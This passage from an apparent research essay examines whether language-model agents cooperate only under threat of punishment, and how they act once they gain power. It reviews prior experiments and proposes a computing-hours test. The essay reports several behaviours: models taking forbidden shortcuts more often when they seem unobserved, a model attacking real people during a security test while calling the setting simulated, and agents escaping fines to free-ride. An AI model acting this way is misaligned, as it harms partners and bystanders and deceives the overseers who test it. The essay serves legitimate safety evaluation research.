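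Leaving the sanctioning group doesn't fully explain the low contributions. At medium reasoning, o3-mini never left the group and still gave only 11 tokens. GPT-4o-mini spent 41% of its turns outside the group, where nobody could fine it, yet it never gave 5 tokens or less, so the threat of a fine can't explain why it kept contributing. The threat was also weaker in practice than the rules allowed. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while GPT-4o hardly punished at all and Llama-3.3-70B gave about 17 rewards for each punishment.

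o1-mini is the best candidate for an agent escaping punishment in order to defect. It chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time and contributed 5 tokens or fewer almost as often. In one explanation, it wrote that others had been giving about 10 tokens and that, without enforcement, it should give nothing. If six others each give 10, an agent gets 33.7 by giving nothing and 26 by giving 10.

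Even so, fear of fines doesn't seem to have been o1-mini's main reason for leaving. GPT-4o sorted the models' stated reasons into categories, and only 7.4% of o1-mini's explanations for its choice of group mentioned avoiding punishment. Far more mentioned reducing risk (36.7%) or keeping things simple (27.3%). When the experimenters cut the effect of a punishment token from 3 to 1, o1-mini chose the sanctioning group 35% of the time instead of 28%, a small change for a single run.

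Whatever its motive, an agent that moves to the group without sanctions escapes punishment, because nobody there can fine it for what it contributes. The move doesn't give it power over a particular partner, since every agent has the same choice in every round, and an agent that leaves gives up its share of what the sanctioning group produces. It can free-ride only on others who made the same choice, and they can free-ride on it. It also can't contribute nothing in the sanctioning group and leave before it is fined, because the fines come in the same round. The experimenters reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could follow a former partner or retaliate against one.

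### Adding an exit later

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), language models played a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which either player could, from the start, end the match after any round and go on to a new opponent. Three small models cooperated between 13% and 59% of the time, depending on the model and on whether they played for themselves, for a team or for both.

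Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, let eight agents drop or add partners after each round. In single-model groups, Mistral always cooperated and Phi3 cooperated 32% to 43% of the time. Agents told to maximize their own wealth cooperated 89% of the time, compared with 65% for agents given neutral instructions. The wealth-maximizing agents may have expected partners to drop them if they defected, but neither study tested agents that could not leave their partners, so the effect of being able to leave is unknown.

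No published experiment appears to let language models or reinforcement learners settle into cooperation and then give one of them a way to leave.

In *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, Orbell and Dawes (1993) compared people who had to play a prisoner's dilemma with people who could decline. When play was optional, people earned more overall, and those who intended to cooperate did better relative to the rest. Intending cooperators were no better at spotting defectors, but they were more willing to play, so they met one another more often. In a later experiment, reported in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, people rejected intending cooperators more often than intending defectors, which suggests that people may even be worse than chance at choosing partners.

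*Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013) added an exit option, but only after cooperation had broken down. Its 144 participants played in groups of six that changed every period. A player could pay 10 units to give the other five a total of 20 units. After ten periods, most people were defecting, and the experimenters introduced new rules for ten more periods, with 24 people under each set of rules.

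In one condition, defectors paid a fine of 5, which was too small to make cooperation more profitable than defection. People cooperated 55% of the time. When they could also avoid the fine by sitting out a period, they did so 15% of the time, and those who stayed in cooperated 45% of the time. Counting the exits, about 38% of all choices were cooperative. Final earnings averaged 133 units without the exit option and 115 with it, which was no more than people earned with neither a fine nor an exit. With so few people, chance could account for some of the difference.

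Without a fine, people left only 1% of the time, and cooperation was not significantly different with an exit (21%) than without one (15%). When there was no fine but cooperators received a reward of 5, cooperation was 49% with an exit and 32% without one, although people left only 2% of the time.

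## What restraint or exploitation after the shift can show

No experiment described so far compares how a language model treats the same partners before and after it gains power over them. Suppose an experiment did this by making an agent immune to fines from a partner with which it had been sharing fairly. The result alone would not show that an agent that started taking more had shared only to avoid the fines, or that an agent that carried on as before was sincere.

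### If the agent starts to exploit

The argument that its earlier cooperation was instrumental has four premises:

1. The agent cooperated while its partner could retaliate.
2. The switch removed the retaliation and changed nothing else that mattered to the agent.
3. The agent then chose a move that it knew would benefit itself at its partner's expense.
4. An agent whose cooperation didn't depend on retaliation would not have chosen that move.

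The last premise holds only if the gain from exploiting the partner stays the same after the shift, since even an agent that cares about its partner may exploit it for a larger gain. A fair test therefore has to remove the punishment for exploitation without changing the gain.

An agent that exploits its partners may be wrong about what serves its own interest. GPT-4o-mini's kings in SovSim took nearly everything and lost most of what they could have earned, so we can learn little from their behavior about whether self-interest would have kept them cooperative.

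Role-play is another possibility, although Borah's test with neutral names counts against it for two models. A model can also reason that nobody real will suffer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case from July 2026 in which an Anthropic model, during a security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. On that advice, researchers should test the role-play explanation rather than accept it because the model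 gives it.

The agent may also have come to interpret the task differently. If a chatbot is suddenly told that its partner can no longer fine it, it might take this as a hint that it should use the opportunity. Even a change with no strategic importance can disrupt play. When Yao and colleagues gave agents only the sum of everyone's actions, which was enough to work out the payoffs, the agents behaved somewhat erratically instead of learning to cooperate.

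Finally, an agent may strike first because it expects its partner to attack. This is more likely after it gains a weapon than after it becomes immune, since an armed agent can still be harmed.

Even if none of these explanations applies, the agent's earlier cooperation may have been intrinsic until power changed the agent, as Hume's example of the Europeans suggests. An agent that had been waiting for its chance should exploit its partner as soon as it understands its position, while an agent that is losing concern for its partner would probably take some rounds to show it. The timing is only weak evidence, because a cautious opportunist might also exploit its partner only slightly at first.

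### If the agent holds back

The argument from restraint to intrinsic cooperation also has four premises:

1. After the switch, the agent took less than it could have.
2. Taking more would have left it better off over the whole of the remaining game.
3. The agent knew this.
4. It didn't expect anyone else to reward its restraint or punish its greed.

The premise about the whole game can be false if restraint serves an agent's long-run self-interest, as when a selfish king in SovSim leaves the pool intact until the last round.

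Cooperation out of habit is harder to classify. In the game that Huynh and colleagues used, six players who each contribute 2 units for ten rounds reach the target of 120 exactly. A model could calculate this once, repeat its answer every round, and look cooperative without considering anyone's interests. If the habit continues after partners lose the ability to retaliate, it counts as intrinsic cooperation. But it may disappear as soon as something prompts the agent to reconsider, so it doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do in other situations.

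An agent may also fail to notice its power, like the neural networks that never learned what the bow of light could do. Or it may suspect that it is in a test, where its partner can't punish it but its developers could retrain it or decide not to release it. Its restraint may then be instrumental cooperation with its developers.

### Models that recognize tests

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release and describes its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report. A model that considers the question may still decide that the situation is real, and it may behave the same either way.

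Some evidence suggests that suspecting a test affects what models do. Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal states in transcripts from its own audit, and a judge score how far awareness of a test had shaped a choice. For Mythos 5.2, the judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the changes in those choices.

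peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such a change directly. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and tested only this added line because it had been the most telling change to the prompt in an earlier study.

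Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is, if it exploits a partner only because it believes the partner is imaginary. More realistic tests can reduce this problem. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models in it considered the possibility of a test substantially less often. A game with numbered rounds and a table of payoffs is very unrealistic, so a test of power would also be better if it resembled ordinary work.

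### A design that separates the explanations

Suppose a coding agent divides 6 hours of computing time each day between its own project and a partner's. An even split gives each 3 hours. The agent can instead take 5 hours, but the changeover wastes the remaining hour, so the partner gets none. The partner can respond by canceling 4 of the agent's hours on the same day, which leaves the agent with 1. These hours match the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier.

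The experimenters script the partner to cancel hours after every grab and at no other time. The rules state from the start that canceling affects only that day's hours, so grabbing today can't reduce an agent's hours on later days. They also state that the partner has no other way to affect the agent's hours, so an immune agent can't lose any hours to the partner.

After a period of steady sharing, the agent reads a notice that its partner can no longer cancel its hours. The experimenters choose the day at random and give no warning. Some days later, the agent reads another notice that the partner has this power again. The agent never learns how long the project will last, because cooperation can collapse near a known end. *SODE* (2026), a study of social behavior among language-model agents, calls this the unraveling effect. Canceling takes effect at once, so a calculating agent would have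 no reason to behave differently on the last day, but models such as GPT-4o may grab more in a final round simply because it is final.

Before each choice, the experimenters ask the agent how many hours each side would get if the agent grabbed. The correct answer is 1 and 0 while canceling works, and 5 and 0 afterwards. They have to ask this throughout every run, including the control runs, because the question itself might suggest grabbing. An agent that passes such a check may still not use what it knows. In one of Borah's quizzes, o4-mini detected every false announcement about the size of the pool, yet its groups lasted only 1.2 rounds on average in the game with announcements.

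There are also two control groups. In one, the partner loses its power to cancel, but a grab brings the agent only 2 hours, less than it gets from sharing. In the other, the agent reads that the record of canceled hours has moved to a separate page, but nothing important changes. The table shows what each explanation predicts after the first notice in each group and after canceling returns in the main group. In every case the agent shares at first.

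| Explanation | Immune, a grab brings 5 | Immune, a grab brings 2 | Irrelevant notice | Canceling returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental cooperation | grabs | shares | shares | shares |
| Intrinsic cooperation | shares | shares | shares | shares |
| Playing a tyrant, or reading immunity as an order to grab | grabs | grabs | shares | shares |
| Treating any notice as a cue to change | grabs | grabs | grabs | shares |
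| Habit, not noticing, or suspicion of a test | shares | shares | shares | shares |

If each of the three periods lasts ten days, an instrumental cooperator in the main group gets 30 + 50 + 30 = 110 hours and leaves its partner with 60. An agent that shares throughout gets 90, and so does its partner. An agent that becomes greedier only because the project has gone on for a long time should keep grabbing once canceling is possible again, even though grabbing then earns it 1 hour a day and sharing would earn it 3.

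The explanations for restraint all predict sharing everywhere, so the experimenters need extra checks to tell them apart. The question about hours identifies agents that haven't understood their new position. To detect habit, the experimenters can swap the letters that stand for the two choices in some runs. An agent that has typed "A" to share for ten days and keeps typing it out of habit will now grab by accident, while one that cares about the outcome will switch to "B". To check whether agents share because they suspect a test, the experimenters can add peralice's line to half the runs. If agents share much more often with the line than without it, some of their restraint is meant to look good to the experimenters. If the line makes no difference, the agents may not care whether they are being tested, or they may already have recognized the test.

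An agent that still shares may care about its partner only up to a point. By the earlier formula, an agent that shares when a grab would bring 4 hours must value each of its partner's hours at least a third as much as its own, unless it is following a rule against grabbing. That minimum rises to two thirds when a grab would bring 5 hours, and to equal value at 6. The number of canceled hours must rise with the prize so that a punished grab always leaves 1 hour. Researchers should test several prize sizes because behavior may change abruptly. When Yao and colleagues gave two agents slightly different valuations, both kept cooperating, but once the gap passed a certain size, they suddenly switched to selfish play.

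If the prompt tells the agent to get as many computing hours as it can, an agent that grabs them is following instructions. If the prompt leaves that goal out, the agent may share because it has no use for the hours. There is no clean solution, but one compromise is to give the agent a project that goes better with more computing time, so that it has its own reason to take the hours.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can't read a notice, so it would need practice with immunity in other games before the run. Otherwise, like the gridworld networks, it might hold back out of ignorance.

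### How the existing experiments compare

The table sets the main experiments against this design.

| Experiment | Does one agent gain power partway through? | Does using the power pay that agent? | Main explanations left open | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's gridworld | Yes | Yes | The agent memorized one sequence of moves | One trained agent |
| *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Yes | Agents never discovered the new option, or learned the bow as a trigger | 100 runs per trained agent in each setting |
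| Cox and colleagues' kings (2011) | No | Yes | Kings reacted to the peasants' choices and to the game's description | 19 king groups per game |
| Bone and colleagues' unequal fines (2015) | Only with a new partner | Yes, until the partner responds | Weak partners cooperated less | 120 people |
| Borah's kings | No | Emptying the pool pays only in the last round | Error, fear and a known last round | 5 runs per model |
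| Seyedin and colleagues' managers | In some versions | Yes, until the others stop contributing | The main results don't follow one agent into and out of the role | 5 trials per condition |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues' cheating host | No | Yes | The exempt agents didn't know they were exempt | 5 runs |

None of these experiments includes a change that is as new to the agents as the shift in power but irrelevant to it. One version of Seyedin and colleagues' game does include a kind of reversal, because the manager's role rotates every round. Each manager soon becomes a worker again, and the next manager can fine it. Researchers could compare each agent's contributions as manager and as worker without new runs. However, a manager that knows another agent will take over has a selfish reason to behave well while in charge.

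### How many runs it takes

If an agent exploits its partner in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no exploitation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without exploitation | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
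| 300 | 1.0% |

An agent that never exploits its partner in five runs, the number Borah used for each model and game, might still do so almost half the time. After sixty runs without exploitation, the rate could still be as high as about 5%, or around 50 cases if a thousand companies each gave such an agent this kind of power.

Fable 5.2's results show how easily a small test can miss the behavior it is meant to detect. At the 7% rate that peralice measured with the added line, a set of five runs would include no shortcuts about 70% of the time. Even at 34%, one in eight such sets would include none.

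A single clear case can show that exploitation happens, but not that the new power caused it. Suppose three of five agents grab after becoming immune and none of five grab after the irrelevant notice. If the type of notice made no difference, all three grabs would still fall in the immune group one time in 12. If all five immune agents grab and no others do, that split would occur by chance one time in 252.

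These figures assume independent runs. Ten days within one run don't count as ten trials, because the agent can see what it did before. Sixty runs of one prompt at temperature 0 may be nearly identical, so the experimenters should also vary the names, the wording and the kind of project.
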